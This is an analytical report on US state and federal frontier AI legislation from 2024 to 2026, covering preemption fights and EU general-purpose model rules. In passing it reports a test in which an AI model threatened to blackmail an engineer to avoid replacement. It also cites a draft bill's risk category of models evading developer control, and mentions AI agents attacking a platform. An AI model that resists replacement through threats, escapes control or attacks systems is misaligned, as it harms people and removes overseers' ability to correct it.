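New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, by 58 votes to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. Its sponsors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, both Democrats; Bores later ran for Congress. In that form the bill closely resembled SB 1047. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* reports that the bill also required developers to ensure that their models did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in losses.

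Besides signing or vetoing this bill outright, Governor Kathy Hochul could sign it in return for the legislature's promise to pass a second bill changing it, a New York custom known as "chapter amendments". No law compels the legislature to keep such a promise, but MultiState's *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate* (2025) notes that no legislature had yet broken one, and that Hochul had demanded such changes to about one bill in seven.

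Governor Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace the bill's text with a near-verbatim copy of SB 53, according to City & State New York (2025). Technology lobbyists had pressed for the same thing. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports their argument that state laws should be uniform so that companies know what to expect. Hochul gave a different reason in her approval message, saying that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025). Both reasons have some merit. "Unreasonable risk" is vague, as critics of SB 1047 had also said, and a company that serves the whole country gains from having one set of forms. But uniformity could equally have been an argument for making California's law stricter.

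The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act regained some of what they had lost. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office receives the reports. But the maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million, and the act no longer includes a duty to avoid unreasonable risk. Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and the amending bill on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment also limits the heavier duties to developers above a revenue threshold.

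IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the signed act. Tech:NYC (2025), the local industry group, welcomed its alignment with California. Shortly before the signing, the super PAC Leading the Future ran a television advertisement claiming that Bores's bill would "crush innovation". OpenAI's president is one of the PAC's main donors, so the company's endorsement of the act does not fully reflect its leadership's politics.

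### Illinois: SB 315 and the audit

Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. California had dropped this requirement, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) describes it as absent from both the California and New York laws. Most of SB 315's other provisions follow the same template as those laws. The safety plan becomes compulsory in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the whistleblower rules start in January 2027.

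The bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to AnIntent's *Illinois SB 315 frontier AI audits* (2026), which cites NBC News. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The state Senate's Republican caucus published a plain summary of the law's reporting deadlines and audit requirement on its website (Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026)). Nothing in the summary suggests that the party saw the law as a defeat.

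The audit gives the published plan some force, whereas under SB 53 the state largely has to trust a company's account of its own conduct. But the audit only checks whether a developer follows its plan, so a developer with an undemanding plan could pass every year. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports the CCIA's objection that no credible body of independent AI auditors exists yet. That may be true, but people are unlikely to train as auditors unless companies are required to hire them. California's July draft had proposed waiting until 2030 because of the lack of auditors, and Illinois allowed about 18 months.

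Two California bills concern who would do the auditing. AB 1405, by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol in a public register and creating a channel for reporting their misconduct. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed in its 2025 form that the state license private bodies to certify AI models as acceptably safe. Certified developers would have gained some protection in injury lawsuits. The register addresses incompetence and fraud among auditors. Certification would have given companies a reason to seek scrutiny voluntarily, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier, and it could have made it harder for victims to win compensation.

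### What made the difference

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Those training a model with over 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Those using over 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Similar, with main duties tied to revenue | Similar, with main duties above $500 million in revenue |
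| Duties | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, tests, reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents within 72 hours | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
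| Liability for harm | State could claim damages | No new liability | No new liability | No new liability |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of training compute cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In California and New York, strict rules met more resistance from Democratic governors than from legislators. California's legislature passed SB 1047, and New York's passed the original RAISE Act almost without dissent in the Senate, but Governors Newsom and Hochul objected to the bills. Any explanation of the later successes therefore has to account for what the two governors would sign.

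Lighter duties are the most likely reason these bills became law, and New York provides the clearest comparison. Within six months, with the same legislature and sponsors, Governor Hochul declined to accept a bill with a duty to avoid unreasonable risk and then accepted one without it. Jacobson and colleagues' work on early state AI laws also suggests that disclosure requirements would have broad support. It does not explain why the state senate voted 58 to 1 for the stricter version, unless many senators expected the governor to soften it.

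The revenue threshold probably mattered less than its prominence suggests, because SB 1047's cost threshold already exempted start-ups. A revenue figure is easier to understand, and using one removed the opponents' most popular argument. But it did not address Newsom's first objection to SB 1047, that smaller models could also be dangerous. That objection applies at least as well to SB 53, which he signed, because it keeps the same computing threshold and places its main duties only on companies with large revenues.

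The effect of company support is hard to separate from the effect of the bills' content. Anthropic told California's legislators that it preferred SB 53's disclosure rules to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before, so it supported the bill partly because the duties were lighter. Its support may still have helped the bill become law, because a governor who worries about driving an industry away can point to a leading company that wants the law, even if the trade associations do not.

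Models had also become more capable, and the committee's September analysis described a test in which one of Anthropic's models threatened to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Congress had still passed no law of its own, and in July 2025 the Senate had rejected a proposed ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1. Each new statute also made the next one easier for companies to comply with, because a developer that already publishes a plan for California can send much the same document to New York and Illinois. Lawmakers put the three states' share of the American AI market at about 40 per cent, according to Dougherty (2026).

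Because of that borrowing, the three laws are closer to one success copied twice than to three independent tests. All three states also have Democratic governors and legislatures. Illinois Republicans voted for SB 315, but they were in the minority, where a vote carries little political risk, so their support does not establish that a Republican state would pass it. The failure of SB 1047 may also have helped in 2025 by making a disclosure bill look moderate, but there is no way to test this. Nor does the laws' passage show whether they make anyone safer. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and California does not have to begin publishing its summaries of incidents until the same date.

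### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fears about the technology. Sacks said the company was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

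The economics behind the charge are sound, because much of the cost of lawyers, safety staff and reporting procedures is fixed. If these cost $5 million a year, that would be 10 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 million, 1 per cent at $500 million and 0.05 per cent at $10 billion. A large company could rationally welcome a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals proportionally more.

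Amodei replied for Anthropic a week later that SB 53 exempts companies with revenues below $500 million. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so it would gain nothing by harming them, and that the company would prefer a federal standard. The exemption is only partial, since a smaller developer that trains a frontier model still has to publish a basic report, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. But the expensive duties apply only to companies above the threshold, so SB 53 gives smaller companies a cost advantage over Anthropic, the opposite of what Sacks alleged.

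The threshold does not fully refute the argument. A company with $600 million in revenue bears a proportionally heavier burden than Google, and a future legislature could lower the figure. Sacks could also argue that Anthropic's warnings encourage legislators to write other bills without a threshold. He would need evidence for that, since other AI bills in California dealt with more immediate problems. Trade associations that opposed SB 53, not Anthropic, asked California to extend it to smaller developers.

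Capture can also mean that an industry weakens the rules that apply to it. Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied this in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) by interviewing 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda by influencing which problems policymakers take up. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control over what information officials receive. Seven mentioned the status company experts enjoy among officials, and seven mentioned the media. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals over others. Their answers are informed opinions about how influence works and do not measure how often it succeeds.

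The history of SB 53 and the RAISE Act fits this second meaning of capture better than Sacks's. After industry opposition, California removed audits from its bill and cut the maximum penalty by 90 percent. Lobbyists asked New York to adopt California's weaker text, and it largely did. Some of these changes may have improved the laws, and a legislator who accepts a good objection from a company has not been captured. Still, the companies gained much more from weakening the laws than from any barrier to new rivals.

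*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies also influence regulation less directly, by using technical safety work to steer officials towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. This work includes evaluations, alignment methods (ways of making a model behave as intended) and open releases of models. If a company can say that it already tests its models by the best available method, a legal duty may seem unnecessary, even though the company chose the method and judges its own results. SB 53 partly supports this argument, since it turns the companies' existing practice into the legal requirement. But companies can no longer stop publishing, as they could under a purely voluntary standard. The paper shows how safety techniques can be used to argue against oversight, but it does not show that the techniques fail or that companies developed them for that purpose.

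A later study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), tested for "information capture", in which well-resourced firms overwhelm regulators with technical material. The researchers collected 13,698 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. After removing duplicates and very short submissions, they used language models to extract and help classify the sources cited in the remaining 2,664 comments.

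They found little support for the idea that comments alone work this way. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. About half of business comments cited the company's own work, but other kinds of organisation cited their own work at similar rates. Just 38 organisations from several sectors made more than half of all self-citations.

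Tran and colleagues acknowledge that companies have other routes, including lobbying and testimony to Congress, and that they could not measure whether any comment changed a rule. Citation counts can also mislead, because a company can fill a long submission with technical claims about its own systems and cite nothing when only its engineers know the facts. A low count would then be a sign of the information advantage the researchers were looking for. The data come from federal agencies, so they do not show what happened in Sacramento or Albany.

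### The subpoenas

While SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from several nonprofits that had criticised the company. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy delivered one of the subpoenas to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors. Calvin made it public in October. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group that also supported the bill, received a subpoena too.

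OpenAI issued the subpoenas in a lawsuit that Elon Musk had brought to stop it from restructuring as a more conventional business. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had taken Musk's side by filing a brief in the case. The company therefore had reason to ask who was funding Encode and whether Musk was coordinating critics of his rivals. Musk owns a competitor, and litigants routinely question outsiders who involve themselves in a case.

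Calvin replied that Encode had no funding from Musk and no communications with him to hand over. He objected most to a demand for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees about SB 53, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the affair did not look good.

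Kwon's account explains the questions about Musk's money much better than the request for messages about a California bill, which had little to do with OpenAI's corporate structure. Calvin's suspicion is therefore reasonable, but the request does not prove what OpenAI's executives intended, because lawyers often ask for far more than they expect to get. The bill still passed within weeks, but the subpoenas left small groups with a legal demand to answer from one of the best-funded companies in the world, and many of them, unlike Encode, had no lawyer on staff.

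## The attempt to bar state AI laws, 2025–2026

Shortly before Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, the US Senate rejected a provision that could have stopped California from enforcing it. Supporters of a national ban on state AI laws tried again that winter through a defence bill and an executive order. In 2026 two members of the House offered federal safety rules in exchange for a narrower ban. By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither the ban nor the rules.

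### The moratorium and the 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's main tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill, by a single vote. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules to replace them. A budget package needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but Senate rules confine it to fiscal matters, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the clause as a condition for receiving federal broadband money.

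Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Cruz that made exceptions for child safety and for performers whose voices AI can imitate. She abandoned it a day later, saying that Congress should pass its own protections for children and privacy before blocking state protections. She then forced a vote on removing the moratorium. The Senate removed it by 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

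The margin exaggerates how much the senators agreed, since the 99 who voted to remove the moratorium did not necessarily all want states to regulate AI. Cruz himself voted for removal, because a Republican gained nothing by defending a clause that was about to fail. Republicans held 53 seats and every Democrat opposed the moratorium, so four Republican defections were enough to defeat it, and its supporters could not hold their own party together.

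### The coalition and the Republican split

State officials had the most direct reason to object, because the moratorium would have taken away powers they were already using. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it in May 2025, and 17 Republican governors followed in June. Child-safety groups feared losing state laws on chatbots that talk to minors, and Congress had offered nothing in exchange. Democrats attacked the moratorium as a favour to rich companies. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut said the AI industry "controls this White House" (Weigel, 2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*).

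Conservative populists had their own reasons for opposing the ban. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia had voted for the House package and said afterwards that she had not known the clause was in it. By November she was arguing that states must keep the right to make laws "on AI and anything else". Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, blamed David Sacks for an AI policy that Toscano thought ignored religious voters, workers and parents. The worries Weigel describes on the right are mostly about jobs, loneliness and children, and much less about catastrophe.

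These groups could work together without agreeing about AI because they only needed to keep states free to write their own laws. Greene and Murphy would probably have written very different ones. That shared goal could unite them much more easily than a safety bill, which has to specify who must do what. It also made the alliance fragile, because a proposal that spared child-safety laws, for example, would remove one member's reason to stay.

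Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 to pass a ban on state AI laws, this time by attaching it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Trump backed it. The ban met much the same opposition as in the summer, and the leaders left it out of the bill in early December.

The split also reached Republican states. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia, a former Google employee, proposed a frontier transparency bill with many of the duties in SB 53 and an additional child-protection plan for large chatbots. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then defeated a sitting Republican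 senator in a June primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote. Many factors affect a primary, so the result does not show that voters supported his position on AI, but defying the White House evidently did not prevent him from winning.

Fiefia's experience qualifies the finding that transparency rules attract support from both parties. Utah's Republicans appeared willing to consider such a rule until the staff of a president from their own party intervened. The letter gave Utah legislators another reason to doubt the bill, but they already had ordinary ones, and it might have stalled anyway.

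### The executive order and its condition

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, days after the defence-bill attempt failed. In it, he directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He also used Cruz's method of attaching a condition to broadband money. States with AI laws that the administration considered "onerous" would lose access to any funds left over from the $42.5 billion Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme after they had paid for building networks.

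An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Congress can displace one by statute, and a federal agency sometimes can through a binding regulation, if Congress has given it the authority. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, made this argument against each of the administration's moves. The argument is correct about the order itself, and the order's design partly reflects this limit, because a president who could void state laws would not need a task force to sue over them. The funding condition was a more practical threat, since a governor might give up an AI law to keep the money without any judge deciding whether the threat was lawful.

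Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia separately opposed an attempt by the Federal Communications Commission to displace state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Only two were Republicans, whereas a broad bipartisan group had opposed a clause in a budget bill in May 2025. The measures differed, but Republican officials may have found it easier to oppose that clause than an initiative of Trump's own administration.

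Colorado also became the main target in court. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination by automated decision systems. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced the act with a lighter law based on notifying the people affected. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's criticism that the new law drops "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hurried the legislature, but they were not the only cause, since Colorado had been postponing and reconsidering the act since before the order.

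On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement with a similar aim. According to the proposal, federal law already overrides a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. A policy statement only announces how an agency reads the law, so a court could ignore it. By late November no court had endorsed either the FTC's theory or the task force's.

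The White House had meanwhile gone back to Congress. In its legislative framework of 20 March 2026, it asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which worried EPIC and pleased the trade association CCIA. It also said Congress should leave states free to enforce generally applicable child-protection laws, including against AI-generated abuse material, so child-safety groups had lost nothing by holding out.

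Blackburn proposed her own national framework the same month. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* compares it with the White House's and notes that the White House stopped short of blanket preemption. Blackburn had ended the moratorium, but her proposal showed that she was willing to override state laws on suitable terms, as her remarks in 2025 had implied.

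### The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) credits the announcement with changing the discussion in Washington, where Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing the national-security risks of AI. On 4 June Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with two more House members from each party, released a 269-page discussion draft that combined preemption with federal safety duties.

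The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) placed its main duties on companies that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counted towards the total. A developer with between $50 million and $500 million only had to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer with less than $50 million had no frontier duties, however powerful its model.

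The duties concerned catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of these ways:

- by giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or by doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
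- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition did not cover lawful activity by the federal government. It also did not cover biased hiring, job losses or a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm, which became important when labour and consumer groups read the rest of the bill.

Large developers would have had a year to publish a safety framework and hire a licensed auditor, who would report every six months. Unlike an auditor in Illinois, the auditor would also have judged whether the framework was adequate. The test was whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, allowing for the probability and size of each. There is no agreed way to estimate either the benefits or the risk, and a developer that expected its model to cure several diseases could use the test to justify considerable danger.

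The draft required auditors to be independent of the industry and let the government revoke an auditor's licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. It also protected licensed auditors from lawsuits after a catastrophe unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms would take the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But under this protection, an auditor that was merely careless could lose its licence without owing victims damages.

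A developer that broke the rules would owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. A company that refused to hire an auditor for a year could therefore owe up to $365 million, far above SB 53's maximum. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and sue under the federal law. But the draft did not directly empower any official to halt a dangerous model. It required a developer to report which of an auditor's corrections it had adopted, "if any", but did not expressly require the developer to adopt them.

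In return, states would have lost, for three years, the power to enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They could still regulate how people sell and use AI, apply general laws such as those on fraud, and hear ordinary injury claims. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, according to a document from Trahan's office, the ban would cover a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks. It would also "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, although the bill did not distinguish federalising a law from preempting it.

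### Why safety, labour and consumer groups objected

Safety groups were hostile to the draft even though its federal rules were stricter than any state's in several respects. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn existing minimum standards into a federal maximum. Three years is a long time in this field, and Congress had shown no ability to update a rule quickly. ARI had begun advertising against preemption in Trahan's home state before the draft appeared. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to loss of control but wanted a national standard to "protect at least as much as it preempts".

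They also objected to the timetable. The state laws would have lapsed as soon as the act took effect, while developers would have had up to a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors. The federal duties and the preemption would both have expired three years after enactment, so states would have given up three years of authority in exchange for about two years of audits. Bullock judged the draft the best federal proposal on frontier safety so far, but still thought its preemption made it harmful overall.

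Labour and consumer groups had a different complaint, that the ban was broader than the federal duties. Those duties covered only catastrophic risk and a few frontier developers, while the ban covered state laws on the development of *any* AI model. The exception for state laws applied to activities "upon or after" release. If a state required the maker of a hiring tool to test it for racial bias before selling it, a company could therefore argue that the requirement regulated development and was void, even though no federal rule on bias would replace it. The draft had a section on workers, but much of it dealt with forecasts, surveys and training.

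A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned on 16 June that technology companies would "weaponize" the clause in court. Although the lawmakers had an interest in keeping their own powers, their prediction seems fair, because lawyers test the boundaries of any preemption clause and the line between building a model and using it is blurry. For instance, a company may retrain a model after releasing it.

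Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes House Democrats rejecting Obernolte and Trahan's draft within hours of its release. Democratic leaders were preparing their own AI agenda for the midterms. Some of the industry, the other side of the proposed trade, also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

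### A patchwork, China and federal expertise

The main argument for preemption is that a company serving the whole country cannot reasonably follow fifty different sets of rules. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so over 90 per cent of the estimate depends on his assumption about how much state laws slow adoption.

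The number of laws is better evidence than the savings, but the count includes rules on deepfakes, privacy, hiring and much else. The state frontier laws are few and similar, and a developer can meet all their reporting deadlines by keeping to the shortest one. Rules conflict only when obeying one means breaking another. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) gives an example from Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive: some online-safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal data they could use to do it.

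That is a real problem, but the June draft would have done little about it, because it left laws on the use of AI in place. The draft would also have done little to address Schruers's concern for small businesses, since few of them train frontier models. Obernolte and Trahan proposed to override state laws in the area where those laws differed least. They had political reasons for this, since attempts to override consumer and child-safety laws had already failed, but as a result the strongest examples of a patchwork did not support their bill.

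The argument is more persuasive as a forecast. Illinois had already added an audit requirement, and other states could add their own auditors, thresholds and definitions. In May 2026 Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation, said that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits (reported in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026)). He is probably right about the politics, because each state that sets up an office and procedures then has a reason to defend them.

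Supporters also cited competition with China. Josh Vlasto, spokesman for Leading the Future, asked Weigel whether Americans would rather the United States or China controlled the transition to AI. Competition with China is a reason to avoid rules that seriously slow American developers, but the state frontier laws mostly require developers to publish and follow safety plans, which the largest developers already had. Audits might cost them more, whether a state or the federal government required them.

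Expertise is a better argument for federal control. A biological weapon or an escaped model would not stop at a state border, and federal officials can use classified intelligence that California officials cannot. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already worked voluntarily with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would have received $100 million a year under the June draft. Fiefia opposed broad preemption but thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, doubted that existing agencies had enough expertise or coordination.

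These arguments favour a strong federal regulator, but Congress could create one without stopping California from requiring more. Barring state laws requires a further reason, such as a state rule that interferes with federal testing. Defenders of state laws could also point out that Congress had enacted no frontier AI law, and that the moratorium and the executive order would have removed state rules without replacing them. That objection is much weaker against a bill with audits and daily fines, which may be why critics of the June draft shifted their attention from the lack of federal minimum standards to the limit on stricter state rules.

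### The FRONTIER Act and the rewrite after the election

On 23 July 2026 the same six sponsors introduced the frontier part of their draft as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan shows that they had rewritten much of it.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Any law specifically on developing AI models | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
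| Duration | Three years | No expiry date in the sponsors' summary |
| Compliance audit | Every six months, above $500 million in revenue | Every year, above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Assessment of whether safeguards are adequate | Same developers, every six months | Continuing, above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending |
| Power to stop a model | No direct power | Commerce secretary, for up to 45 days provisionally or 90 days by renewable final order |
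| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation per day | The same, and $10 million for defying an emergency order |

The new thresholds addressed an old objection to revenue-based rules. A company that spends billions on training before it has many customers would now face an annual audit, though companies with revenue below $50 million would still be exempt. The narrower preemption clause resolved most of the complaints from labour and consumer groups by preserving general laws, rules on using AI, protections for minors and states' own purchasing rules. For groups focused on catastrophic risk, the bill added a power to halt models, but it now explicitly targeted the state laws they cared about most. ARI responded with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

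Nat Purser, who had criticised the June draft, called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date in an endorsement reproduced by Capitol Releases, citing its narrower preemption as one reason. But the scope of the preemption was unclear. The clause barred "new substantive obligations", which might mean only those that states adopted later, yet the sponsors' summary named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws it was aimed at. The bill would also have made the commerce secretary's orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This appears to conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

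OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The company had already favored federal over state regulation when it opposed SB 1047, so this was only a partial change of position. It also had reason to want to appear responsible, because its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July and Senator Hawley was opening an investigation. These motives don't make the proposal wrong, and OpenAI's support for binding rules weakened the claim that they would cripple American AI, since it was one of the leading American developers. But a company's call for national rules does little to resolve the dispute over state laws until the company says whether stricter ones should survive.

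Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and on 19 November Trahan published a new outline of her bill. It replaces the ban with "floor preemption", which would override state laws less protective than the federal one but leave more protective ones in force. The federal minimum wage similarly lets states require higher pay. According to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), she also planned broader incident reporting, and disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

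The change gives critics of the ceiling most of what they wanted, but the industry loses most of the uniformity that had attracted it to a federal law. A company would still have to follow the strictest state on each point. Courts or regulators would also have to decide what "more protective" means. If a state required incident reports within 24 hours but no audit, its law would be stricter than the federal one in one respect and weaker in another. The answer could then depend on whether a judge compared whole statutes or single provisions.

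Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the start of December, and Trahan had not released a full text. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, the newly elected chair of the House Democratic caucus, was drafting a testing and audit bill. Lieu accepts that federal rules may displace some state ones but rejects a federal ceiling on state rules. H.R. 9925 was still in committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January.

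The new majorities make it unlikely that Congress will bar states from passing stricter AI laws, but they do not guarantee federal minimum standards. With 56 seats in the Senate, Democrats will need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Losing Obernolte as a co-sponsor would therefore make it harder for Trahan to win Republican votes, because he is one of the few senior Republicans who have endorsed binding audits. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia and Butler both doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year. Schruers expected Congress to do something, though perhaps not much. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah in the coming session.

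## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

The European Union has a single binding law on frontier models for its whole market, while Congress has failed to pass one. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws and enforces some of them, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product-safety law. The proposal sorted AI systems by use and put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. ChatGPT fitted this scheme badly because it had no single use, so in June 2023 the directly elected European Parliament voted to put duties on the companies that develop the underlying models. National governments also had to agree, and Germany, France and Italy, the EU's three largest economies, tried to block those duties.

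### What the Act requires

The Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose AI models began a year later. These are models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The developer must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training material.

A model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Chun and colleagues describe this figure as a reported compromise between the 10^24 and 10^26 that Parliament and the Commission had demanded. The threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws, so it covers more models. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), developers of these models have extra duties to test them, including by organised attempts to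 find weaknesses and misuse, and to assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. Publishing a model under an open licence does not remove these duties.

The AI Act goes further than California's SB 53 by requiring companies to reduce risk. It does not say how much risk is acceptable, and nobody has to approve a model before release. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, far above SB 53's maximum for a violation.

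### The French, German and Italian paper of 2023

On 18 November 2023, less than three weeks before the planned final round of talks, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding duties on "foundation models", then the usual term. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, the three governments argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology itself. They proposed that developers publish a technical sheet on each model under a code of conduct, and face penalties only after repeated breaches. Baker McKenzie (2023) reports that the commitments would have applied to companies of every size.

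A Parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war" in Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat in the Parliament, said that even self-regulation would need minimum standards on transparency, cybersecurity and information, which was what Parliament was asking for. If he was right, the remaining dispute was mostly about whether anyone could enforce those standards.

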